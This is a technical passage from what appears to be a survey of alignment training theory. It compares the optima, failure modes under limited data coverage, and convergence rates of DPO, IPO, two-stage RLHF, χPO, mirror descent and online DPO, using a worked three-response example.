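Training on a pair pushes up the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The push has a weight that starts at ½ and shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. In the running example (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), judges choose response B over response A 73% of the time. At the optimal policy π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), each label for B has a weight of 0.27 and each label for A has a weight of 0.73. Multiplying each weight by how often its label occurs gives 0.73 × 0.27 for B and 0.27 × 0.73 for A, so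 the two pushes cancel on average.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

The pushes can cancel only if some judges choose A. If every judge chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so no finite gap minimises it. This is true for any β, so the KL weight no longer limits the policy. Small samples are often unanimous. Three independent judges would all choose B 39% of the time, and with one judgment per pair, every pair is unanimous. Then only the parameters that responses share, or stopping training early, can keep the log-ratios finite.

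A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in principle. In practice, according to Calandriello and colleagues, the separate reward model provides important regularisation, and DPO can drift towards deterministic answers without it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) as a remedy. They write the objective in terms of p(y ≻ y′), the probability that a judge prefers y to y′:

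E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ.

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If it is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′) and the objective is J_β minus a constant. This case includes both RLHF and DPO. However, log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and at 100% they become infinite and outweigh any KL penalty. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the same rise adds only 0.009 to Ψ.

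The objective is now a KL-penalised reward problem in which the reward of y is its win rate against μ, written p(y ≻ μ). The solution follows from the formula for π*:

π_IPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β).

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, if both responses are drawn independently from μ, this policy also minimises the squared IPO loss described earlier, which fits ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) to the fixed margin 1/(2β). Averaged over labels and opponents, the target for y is its win rate divided by β, minus a constant. A pair whose labels all agree therefore has a target of 1/(2β) instead of infinity. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

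IPO avoids the infinite target because its objective has a different optimal policy. The table gives the optima for the running example, assuming unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or two-stage RLHF, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.427 | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| IPO, β = 0.2 | 0.173 | 0.303 | 0.524 |

At β = 1, IPO barely moves the policy, because the win rates of A, B and C (0.35, 0.57 and 0.76) are much closer together than their rewards. A smaller β brings the policy near π*, but no β gives exactly π* with these comparisons, because the rewards are evenly spaced and the win rates are not.

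IPO's optimum also depends on μ, even when the comparisons include every response. If the pairs came from π* instead of the reference policy, the gap in win rate between B and C would grow from 0.19 to 0.22, and IPO would favour C over B more strongly. DPO's optimum would stay the same under the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues prove that with Bradley–Terry preferences IPO always orders the log-ratios by reward, so μ affects how far apart the log-ratios are but not their order.

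*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's target margin, which is the same for every pair, is too large for two nearly equal responses and too small for two very different ones. This objection is weaker when each pair has many judgments, because opposing labels average out and the effective target reflects the strength of the preference. With one judgment per pair, IPO can learn that strength only from other comparisons.

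### Preferences that no single reward explains

Suppose judges prefer D to E 60% of the time, D to F 60% of the time, and E to F 90% of the time. No Bradley–Terry reward produces these figures, because if D is slightly better than E, and E is far better than F, then D should beat F more than 90% of the time.

If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives E the highest reward, because E wins 65% of its comparisons and D only 60%. Yet a majority prefers D to each of the other two. DPO and two-stage RLHF both make this error when they use the same pairs, because they fit the same likelihood. A failure of the Bradley–Terry model therefore makes both methods depart from what people want in the same way.

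IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but with uniform sampling it also favours E, because its reward is the average win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution μ makes IPO favour the response that beats every other by majority for every set of preferences that has one. For any given set, though, some μ will. For example, if 60% of the responses in the comparisons were D and 20% each were E and F, D's win rate would be 54% and E's 52%, so IPO would favour D. A developer would need to know the preferences to choose such a μ, although sampling from a model that already tends to produce preferred responses would shift μ in the right direction.

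### A policy class that is too small

The likelihood argument also assumes that the policy class and the reward class match. In practice, a reward model may represent preferences that the policy cannot carry out. The restricted model above, for example, must keep the probabilities of B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. With an accurate reward model, the second stage of RLHF finds this model's best policy, (0.198, 0.481, 0.321), which has a penalised score of 0.927.

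DPO's result, like that of the squared loss on pairs, depends on the mix of pairs. If the pairs come from the reference policy, DPO gives (0.209, 0.475, 0.316), which scores almost the same. If judges compare A with C nine times for every comparison of A with B, it gives (0.134, 0.520, 0.346), which scores 0.913. The two-stage result stays at 0.927 because a sufficiently flexible reward model learns each reward separately and the second stage weights them by what the policy produces.

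*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference in terms of two divergences. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which tends to concentrate probability on the main peaks of π*. The paper argues that DPO corresponds to minimising KL(π* ‖ π), which tends to spread probability over everything π* might produce, including the poor responses between two peaks. The correspondence is not exact for ordinary pairs. In the restricted example, minimising KL(π* ‖ π) would give A a probability of 0.179, while DPO on pairs from the reference policy gives it 0.209.

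### Responses that nobody compared

If the policy is again unrestricted but judges compare only A and B, even unlimited data fix only the ratio of B's probability to A's, as with REBEL's loss. Both π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) therefore fit perfectly, although the second policy has a penalised score of 0.704, hardly better than the unchanged model's 0.7. The comparisons also provide no information about C's reward. If it were −1, the second policy would score −2.0, while the best policy would score 0.33.

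IPO has the same limitation. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses, but not how far either probability has moved from its value under the reference policy. With too few comparisons, many policies minimise the loss, some of them far from the reference.

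Judges need not compare every pair. Comparing A with B and B with C would determine all the ratios, because these comparisons connect the three responses. But a connected set of comparisons does not determine any ratios involving responses outside it, and a preference dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each prompt.

A language model must therefore generalise through its shared parameters. Suppose a policy can change each log-probability only by adding a weight w times a known quality score, and the scores of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Comparing A with B is then enough to set w = 1, which gives π* exactly. B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.292 even though B won most of its comparisons, because C's rises from 0.2 to 0.529. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain why DPO often lowers the probabilities of both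 the chosen and the rejected response. The fall can be correct if the best response is missing from the data. But if C's true reward were −1, the same model would still raise C's probability to 0.529, which would be wrong.

Song and colleagues turn the problem of missing responses into a comparison between DPO and two-stage RLHF. Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. They assume that this error is equally small for DPO's implicit reward and for a separate reward model, and ask how much penalised score each method can lose. Their bounds, up to constant factors, are:

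| Method | Bound on the loss in penalised score | What the coverage constant measures |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | C_all · √ε | Largest π(y)/π_ref(y) over all policies |
| Reward model plus online optimisation | C_near · √ε | Largest π(y)/π_ref(y) over policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference |

Here R is a limit on the size of the learned rewards. C_near is never larger than C_all, so the guarantee for the two-stage method is at least as good.

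They also prove that DPO and IPO can fail completely without full coverage. Suppose the reference policy never produces some response, and DPO's implicit rewards for all the others are too low by 0.01. At β = 1, the probabilities of the others add up to only 99%, and the remaining 1% goes to the response the reference policy never produces. Its log-ratio is infinite, so the penalised score is −∞, even though the average error on the reference policy's responses is small.

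The two-stage method avoids this failure because its second stage samples from the policy being trained and applies the KL penalty to those samples. In the case where judges compare only A and B, suppose the reward model gives A and B their correct rewards of 0 and 1 and limits all rewards to between 0 and 2. Its reward for C may be wrong, but the resulting policy gives C a probability between 0.13 and 0.53, whereas DPO's loss permits any probability between 0 and 1.

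Song and colleagues acknowledge that the same counterexample could break the two-stage method if the reward model's outputs were unbounded. They consider a bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas a language model's log-ratios have no natural limit. The likelihood argument still holds in a narrower form. The data leave the same rewards undetermined whether training is direct or two-stage, but the two-stage method restricts how an undetermined reward can affect the policy.

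The theorem also compares DPO with a second stage that finds its optimum exactly, which real training does not. The advantage may also be small. In the three-response example with R = 2 and β = 1, every policy is within the permitted KL divergence of 4, so both constants are 5. At β = 10, the permitted divergence is 0.4 and C_near falls to about 3. For a language model, however, C_all is enormous. If each token in a 100-token response has probability one half under the reference policy, the response has probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C_all is at least 10³⁰. A DPO bound with that constant gives no useful guarantee, but that does not show that DPO will do badly on a typical dataset.

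Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that online training did better than offline training even when both used the IPO loss, and that the coverage of the offline data did not convincingly explain the difference.

### Restoring a penalty

If offline methods fail because they do not penalise responses outside the data, developers can add such a penalty. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it from responses sampled from the current policy. These responses don't need labels, so HyPO requires neither a reward model nor new preference judgments, but unlike DPO it requires sampling during training.

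Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarisation with two Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. The divergence is still large, and they report that PPO achieves a higher win rate on this task.

Another proposal, DPO+SFT, adds a term that raises the log-probability of responses from the reference policy, and it requires no new samples. The existing proofs that it protects against poor coverage assume a convex policy class, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class also belongs to it. Neural networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, and Huang and colleagues show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the guarantee fails without convexity.

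Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion for unpaired data in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*. Their method can learn from rejected responses alone, but only with an explicit KL penalty. Lowering the probability of a bad response does not determine which other responses should become more likely, and the penalty favours those the reference policy would have produced.

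Huang and colleagues base their case for a stronger penalty than KL on how reward errors grow as the policy moves. Let e(y) be the error of a learned reward, and let ρ(y) again be π(y)/π_ref(y). The average error on the new policy's responses satisfies

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[ρ · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[ρ²]) · √(E_ref[e²]),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor is the error on the reference policy's responses, which training keeps small. The factor before it determines how much that error can grow when the policy changes, and E_ref[ρ²] is the χ² divergence plus one. A χ² penalty therefore limits the damage that errors in the reward can do.

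A KL penalty can fail to prevent large errors in the reward. Suppose the policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to 10% and scales all the others down by the same factor. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, but E_ref[ρ²] is about 10,000, so the reward's typical error could be about 100 times larger under the new policy.

Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. It replaces log ρ(y) with ρ(y) + log ρ(y), which gives the loss

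L_χPO(π) = −E[log σ(β(ρ(y_w) + log ρ(y_w)) − β(ρ(y_l) + log ρ(y_l)))].

The full version also clips the difference inside σ. The new function comes from repeating DPO's derivation with a χ² penalty added to the KL penalty. The χ² penalty provides the protection, while the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs. Huang and colleagues show that any positive weight on the KL penalty gives the same guarantee.

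If rewards range from 0 to 2 and β = 0.2, the KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. With the χ² penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + 2/0.2 = 11 times. But the χ² penalty also limits how far the policy can move toward good responses that the data cover well. In the running example at β = 1, χPO's optimum is (0.326, 0.335, 0.339), far closer to the reference than π* is.

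The guarantee for χPO compares it with any policy π′ that one might have wanted to learn. With n preference pairs from the reference policy and a well-chosen β, the true mean reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C′ · log(N/δ)/n).

Here C′ is the average of π′(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π′, N is the number of policies in the class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, R is the largest true reward, and V bounds differences in implicit reward. Only the coverage of π′ appears in the bound. The corresponding results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if the data cover the best policy well.

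The conditions are still demanding. The policy class must contain the optimum for the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, is already about 55 at R = 2. The best β depends on C′, which is not known in advance, and choosing β without it multiplies the bound by √C′. The theorem also needs pairs drawn from the reference policy. If judges compared only A and B, χPO's loss would not determine C's probability either. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of π′.

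### Reference policies that favour the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. They require the optimal policy to give the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this holds if

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

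According to the theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data. The condition fails if the reference policy strongly favours the worse response and β is large.

The "only if" part is wrong if equivalence means having the same optimum. In the running example at β = 4, the optimal policy is (0.412, 0.317, 0.271). It ranks the responses in the opposite order to their rewards, so it violates the condition for every pair. Yet DPO with unlimited comparisons of all three responses finds exactly this policy. DPO's derivation uses only differences between log-ratios, which equal the reward differences divided by β regardless of which response is more probable.

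The condition does show that a model can optimise the penalised objective perfectly and still be more likely to give the answer people reject than the one they prefer. Users of either method may not expect this, but it happens because the KL penalty preserves part of the reference policy's bias. Yang and colleagues accept this as the correct trade-off for RLHF. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for IPO, where a pair can have zero loss and still be in the wrong order if log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) is below −1/(2β).

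Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak to correct such pairs. The weight on each pair starts at ½, however biased the reference policy is, but it shrinks before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. For example, if the reference log-probability of the preferred response is 20 lower than that of the rejected one and β = 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.12 by the time the policy gives both responses the same probability, so training on this pair slows but does not stop.

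Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for ranking the recorded pairs correctly. In the DPO loss, this becomes an extra margin that the implicit rewards must exceed, and the margin is larger when the reference policy gives either response a low probability. In their tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates corrected for answer length were 26.6%, 25.1% and 20.4%, respectively. These results support adding the margin, but they do not test the claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF can fail to be equivalent, because CPO aims at a different optimum from both.

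## Convergence theorems when gradients are exact

DPO, squared-loss regression and the penalised policy gradient can all have the same optimum, π*, but take very different amounts of time to reach it. In the theorems below, every update uses an exact average over all possible responses, so there is no sampling noise and only the number of steps matters. Unless stated otherwise, the model has one logit per response.

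### Why the expected reward is not concave

Gradient ascent on a concave function cannot get stuck on a plateau far below the maximum. The expected reward is not concave in the logits, even with only two responses. Suppose their rewards are 0 and 1, and let θ be the second response's logit minus the first's. The expected reward is then σ(θ), an S-shaped curve that is convex for negative θ and concave for positive θ. At θ = −10 its slope is about 0.00005, although the expected reward is still close to 0 and can approach 1.

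Adding a penalty does not make the objective concave. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) note that it stays non-concave with an entropy bonus, which is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The softmax is not the cause either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues point out that the pretraining loss is convex in the same parameters. The squared loss on a fixed batch is also convex in them. The expected reward differs because its slope in each logit contains the factor π(y).

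### The plain policy gradient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that gradient ascent on the logits nevertheless reaches the maximum reward in the limit, but they gave no rate for it. Mei and colleagues supplied one, for rewards between 0 and 1. Their starting point is a form of the earlier bound that relates the gradient to the shortfall, for a problem with a single best response y*:

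size of the gradient ≥ π(y*) · δ, where δ is the shortfall from the maximum reward.

The rate follows in a few lines. The expected reward is smooth enough that a step of size 2/5 gains at least one fifth of the squared gradient. If π(y*) never falls below c during training, each step therefore reduces δ by at least c²δ²/5. Then 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step, and after t steps

δ ≤ 5/(c²t).

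No constant can replace the factor π(y*), because the gradient can be tiny even far from the optimum, as in the earlier example where C had probability 0.001.

How useful the bound is therefore depends on c. If training starts from the uniform policy over K responses, the best response's probability only increases, so c is 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t. From other starting points, c can be far smaller than the best response's initial probability. Mei and colleagues ran the update with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moved towards the second response and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

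The 1/t rate is also the best this method can achieve. Near the optimum, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the shortfall δ, so a step of bounded size reduces δ by only an amount of order δ². Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Convergence can be much slower in problems with several successive actions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes some in which the plain gradient takes exponentially many steps, or more, just to bring the error below a constant.

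### Adding a penalty

With an entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues obtain a linear rate, which means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The same calculation works for a KL penalty towards any reference policy. Let s(y) be the error in the logit of y, measured from the logits of π*. A gradient step of size α on J_β changes it to

(1 − αβπ(y)) · s(y) + αβπ(y) · s̄,

where s̄ is the average error under the current policy. Each error moves a fraction αβπ(y) of the way towards the average. Once all errors are equal, the policy is π*. The rarest response moves most slowly, so it sets the pace. If no probability falls below c, the shortfall in the entropy-regularised objective shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αβct).

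Here c is the smallest probability of *any* response, whereas in the unpenalised rate it was the smallest probability of the best response. In the three-response example (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), the smallest probability at the optimum is 0.179, so near the optimum each step of size 1 removes at least about 18% of the remaining spread in the errors. A language model has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses, so c is at most about 10⁻⁵¹ and the linear rate guarantees almost no progress per step.

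Huang and colleagues give a bound that avoids the smallest probability. It covers policies that multiply the reference by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the same features. Let D be the largest distance between two responses' feature vectors times the length of the reward's weight vector. With a suitable step size, the shortfall in J_β after t steps is at most

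e^(D/β) · D² · (1 + D/β)/(2βt).

In the three-response example, D is 2 once the rewards are centred. The bound is about 44/t at β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹¹/t at β = 0.1, because the exponential factor grows quickly as β falls.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed a different penalty, a log barrier, which amounts to KL(uniform ‖ π) and becomes large as any probability approaches zero. With this penalty, gradient ascent on a single prompt comes within ε of the maximum reward in O(K²/ε²) steps. The order of the two policies in the divergence matters a good deal for the lower bound discussed below.

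### Natural gradient and mirror descent

The natural gradient removes the factor π(y) from the update, which improves the convergence rates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the maximum reward, where γ is the discount on future rewards. For a single response γ is zero, so the bound is 2/ε and does not depend on the number of possible responses.

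A short argument for exact mirror descent shows where it went. Let p_t be the probability that the policy at round t gives to the optimal responses, and r_max their reward. The multiplicative update implies two identities:

log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = η r_max − log Z_t,
KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) = η E_{π_{t+1}}[r] − log Z_t.

Subtracting the second from the first removes Z_t. Since the KL divergence is never negative, η times the shortfall at round t + 1 is at most log(p_{t+1}/p_t). Adding up the rounds cancels all the intermediate probabilities and leaves at most log(1/p_0). The mean reward never falls under exact updates, so the latest shortfall is no larger than the average one. Huang and colleagues average over prompts and obtain

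shortfall after t rounds ≤ log C/(ηt),

where C is the starting model's response coverage. For a single round, this is the bound given earlier. For a uniform start with one best response among K, C equals K. Choosing η = log K then turns the bound into 1/t, so the number of responses has moved into the step size. This is a mild price, because log K is only about 117 for 10⁵¹ responses. A pretrained model with a coverage of 6 does better still, since log 6 is about 1.8.

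In the three-response example with η = 1, the shortfall is 0.24 after two rounds and 0.01 after five, while the bound gives 0.80 and 0.32. The bound is loose here because the best response is clearly better than the others. The probability of an optimal response also rises at every round, so exact mirror descent cannot drive it toward zero.

As noted earlier, with a fixed reference and a penalty, a natural-gradient step multiplies the logit error by 1 − αβ, which does not depend on any probability. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves that convergence is also linear in problems with many successive actions. Near the optimum it becomes quadratic, with each new error on the order of the previous error squared. The proof assumes that every action's value is known exactly, but the method remains stable when the values are slightly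 wrong.

| Update | Target | Guarantee after t steps | What the constant depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, no penalty | Maximum reward | 5/(c²t) | Lowest probability of the best response during training |
| Plain gradient with entropy bonus | Penalised optimum | Shrinks as exp(−2αβct) | Lowest probability of any response during training |
| Natural gradient with KL penalty | Penalised optimum | Logit error shrinks as (1 − αβ)^t | Step size and β |
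| Mirror descent, reference reset each round | Maximum reward | log C/(ηt) | Coverage of the starting model |

The last two rows count idealised steps, which a neural network can only approximate. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) still proves a linear rate for policies with fixed features, but only down to an error that reflects what the features cannot represent. The result also requires conditions on the features and on coverage. Without a penalty, the rate that Agarwal and colleagues prove slows from 1/t to 1/√t for restricted policy classes, again with an added error term.

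### Self-improving online alignment

Theorists have also begun to analyse direct preference methods that generate their own data. SAIL, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a problem with two levels: fit a reward to preferences between the current policy's responses, and optimise the policy for that reward. DPO's substitution merges the levels into one objective,

E[log σ(β ℓ(y_w) − β ℓ(y_l))], with both responses drawn from the policy in training.

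Since the policy determines the data, its parameters appear both inside the logarithm and in the sampling. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the resulting curvature in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. For a policy with fixed features of length at most 1, they can guarantee strong concavity only while β times the distance of the parameters from their starting point is below about 0.174. Within this small region, two implicit rewards differ by at most 0.35, so the model cannot assign more than a 59% probability to a judge preferring one response to another.

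They fix this by subtracting γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) from the objective. The curvature of this term is the Fisher matrix, which outweighs the unfavourable terms everywhere in a bounded set of parameters when γ is large enough. Exact projected gradient ascent then converges at a linear rate, and the stochastic version needs on the order of 1/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor. For general networks, they prove only that the original method approaches a stationary point.

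Two features of the result limit its relevance to alignment. First, it assumes that the Fisher matrix has a positive lower bound throughout the set. Together with the limit on the parameters, this assumption excludes cases where a needed response becomes so rare that its gradient vanishes. Second, the fast convergence is to the maximiser of SAIL's objective, which is generally not π*, because the policy can raise its score by producing pairs whose outcome is easier to predict. In the three-response example with Bradley–Terry judges, the gradient at π* is about +0.035 for A, −0.017 for B and −0.018 for C. SAIL would therefore move away from π* and make A, the worst response, more likely, because comparisons with A are the most predictable.

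### A good starting model can lose its best responses

The constants in the plain-gradient rates depend on probabilities reached *during* training, and a good starting model does not necessarily keep them reasonable. Huang and colleagues prove this using a problem with one prompt and a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64.

| Responses | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
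| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The response coverage is 6, so simple resampling works well, and ten draws miss the best response only 16% of the time. REINFORCE with exact gradients, however, initially raises the runner-up's logit faster than the best response's, because the runner-up is twice as common and almost as good. At ε = 0.01, the mean reward starts at 0.49, so the slope is 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 for the best response's logit and 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16 for the runner-up's.

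The bad responses matter because there are so many of them. Each is rare, so its own logit hardly moves (the slope is about −0.002). They lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit rises, which also lowers the best response's probability. According to the proof, the best response's probability stays below four times the combined probability of the bad ones until the collapse is complete, so it shrinks along with theirs. The mean reward rises at every step of this phase, so a reward curve would not reveal the problem.

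Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the mean reward is about 1 − 3ε. To get within ε of the maximum, the best response must overtake the runner-up. But its slope is now its own tiny probability times at most about 3ε. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. For any step size α up to 1/5, they show that the coverage rises from 6 to at least e^(1/(4√ε))/7 on the way. The number of steps before the policy is within ε for good is at least

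e^(1/(4√ε))/(630 α√ε).

Without any penalty, the bound is 2/(315α) · e^(1/(16ε)). With α = 0.2, the two formulas give the following numbers.

| Accuracy ε | Minimum steps, any KL weight | Minimum steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | About 680 | About 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | About 6 × 10¹⁰ | About 10²⁷⁰ |

The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at an accuracy of 1%, although the effect can still appear at that level. Huang and colleagues simulated a variant in which the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and the best response starts with probability 1/16. REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a step size of 1 first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. They chose this variant to make the plateau visible, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the plateau occurs.

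The theorem also concerns the last part of the improvement. In the original construction, REINFORCE comes within about 4ε of the maximum after on the order of 1/(αε) steps, and the exponential delay is in reducing that gap to ε. A developer who would accept the runner-up loses little in this construction, but loses a fifth of the reward in the simulated variant.

### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

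A KL penalty towards the starting model does little to prevent this failure, because the penalty must be weak for π* itself to be accurate enough. In this problem, π* is within ε of the maximum only if β is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. If the best response becomes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times rarer than in the starting model, the penalty adds 10β to its reward, which is at most 22ε. The gradient multiplies this bonus by the response's probability, which is tiny. A stronger penalty would prevent the failure but make the desired accuracy unattainable.

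The theorem covers only the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), contributes β(π_ref(y) − π(y)) to the gradient for each logit, and this does not vanish as π(y) approaches zero. However rare the best response became, its logit would still rise by roughly αβ/6 per step, which should remove the exponential delay in this problem. The optimum for the reversed penalty is π_rev(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)). Its expected reward falls short of the maximum by β times the reference policy's average of (r_max − r)/(λ − r), which is at most β because λ is at least r_max. GRPO's k3 term in the loss has this gradient on fresh data, so what looked earlier like a mistake in estimating the penalty may protect rare responses. The log barrier of Agarwal and colleagues works in the same way.

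### How this fits with the earlier rates

The exponential lower bound and the linear upper bound are compatible because the constant c can be very small. For example, when ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the best response's probability falls below 7e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁰, and β can be at most about 0.0002. The exponent 2αβc is then below 10⁻¹⁴, so the linear rate guarantees a reduction by a factor of e only about once every 10¹⁴ steps, which is consistent with the lower bound of 6 × 10¹⁰ steps.

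The unpenalised 1/t rate still holds for a similar reason. For any one problem, c is a fixed positive number, so the error eventually falls as 1/t. Huang and colleagues choose a new problem for each ε, and c shrinks exponentially along the sequence. An earlier lower bound, which they cite, showed that the plain gradient can stay near a poor response for a time inversely proportional to the best response's *initial* probability. The new result shows that the plain gradient can be slow even when that probability is high.

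The starting probabilities matter, however. If the best response began at least as likely as the runner-up, it would never fall behind under the unpenalised gradient, because it would have both the larger weight and the larger advantage. The danger arises when the model already favours a slightly worse response. Because the construction gives every response its own logit, it is unknown how often shared parameters make this better or worse in a real network.

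### Does online DPO share the problem?

Huang and colleagues extend the warning to a version of online DPO that applies REBEL's squared loss to observed rewards but keeps the starting model as the reference, with both responses sampled from the current policy. They argue that this loss is prone to the same collapse as the penalised objective because the two have the same solution. Their conclusion holds for one way of running the method, but a shared solution is not enough to establish it. Coverage collapse depends on the path that training takes, and two objectives with the same solution can lead to different paths.

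Suppose first that the program takes one gradient step on each fresh batch. By the on-policy identity, the gradient of this loss is −4β times the gradient of J_β. A regression step of size α/(4β) is therefore the same as a REINFORCE step of size α, so both methods follow the same path. The lower bound applies unchanged for α ≤ 1/5.

If the program solves each regression completely before drawing new responses, it reaches π* in one round, and later rounds leave it unchanged. This is because the first batch comes from the starting model, which gives every response a positive probability, so the exact minimiser is π*. In the construction with β = 2ε, π* gives the best response a probability of 0.69 and is within 0.93ε of the maximum reward. An exponential number of rounds is therefore not necessary, and the remark fails in this case.

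A complete solution does not require an exponential number of gradient steps. On a fixed batch, the Fisher matrix of the starting model determines the curvature of the loss, and this matrix does not change as the policy moves. Only two directions matter, because the bad responses all move together. For small ε, the matrix's eigenvalues in these directions are close to 1/4 and 1/9. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 2ε, gradient descent with a step size suited to this curvature needs about 18 steps. If its first step is no larger than REINFORCE's with α = 0.2, it needs about 2.3 million steps, while REINFORCE needs at least 57 billion.

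With the smaller step size, the intermediate policies again shift toward the runner-up first, because it makes up twice as much of the batch. After about 146,000 steps, the odds of the best response against the runner-up are below 10⁻³⁷⁰. Regression recovers because the best response still makes up a sixth of the batch, however low its probability under the current policy. If the program stopped then and drew new responses, the new batch would practically never include the best one. Solving the regression halfway can therefore be as dangerous as taking single steps, and the protection comes from finishing the fit while the data still have good coverage. Since it is common in practice to take only a few steps per batch, the remark by Huang and colleagues probably describes practice better than the complete solution does.

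Actual online DPO uses preferences and a logistic loss, for which the on-policy identity does not hold, so the lower bound does not carry over directly. Its gradient shows the same weakness, however. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes each pair's contribution to the gradient as the probability of sampling that pair times the difference between the true and the predicted preference. If the pairs come from the current policy, a response that has become rare receives almost no correction. Uniform sampling keeps every weight fixed, and the paper proves that DPO with exact gradients and a fixed reference then converges at a linear rate. Specially designed mixed samplers make the rate quadratic by changing only how pairs are chosen, with the same reference and optimum.

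## Convergence theorems when learning from samples

Real training cannot compute exact averages over all possible responses. Each round draws a finite batch of responses, usually from the latest policy, and fits the policy to that batch imperfectly, so an error in one round also affects the data for later rounds. Theorems about this process bound how large the errors may be, and some also bound how many responses and gradient steps it takes to keep them that small.

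### REBEL's reduction to supervised learning

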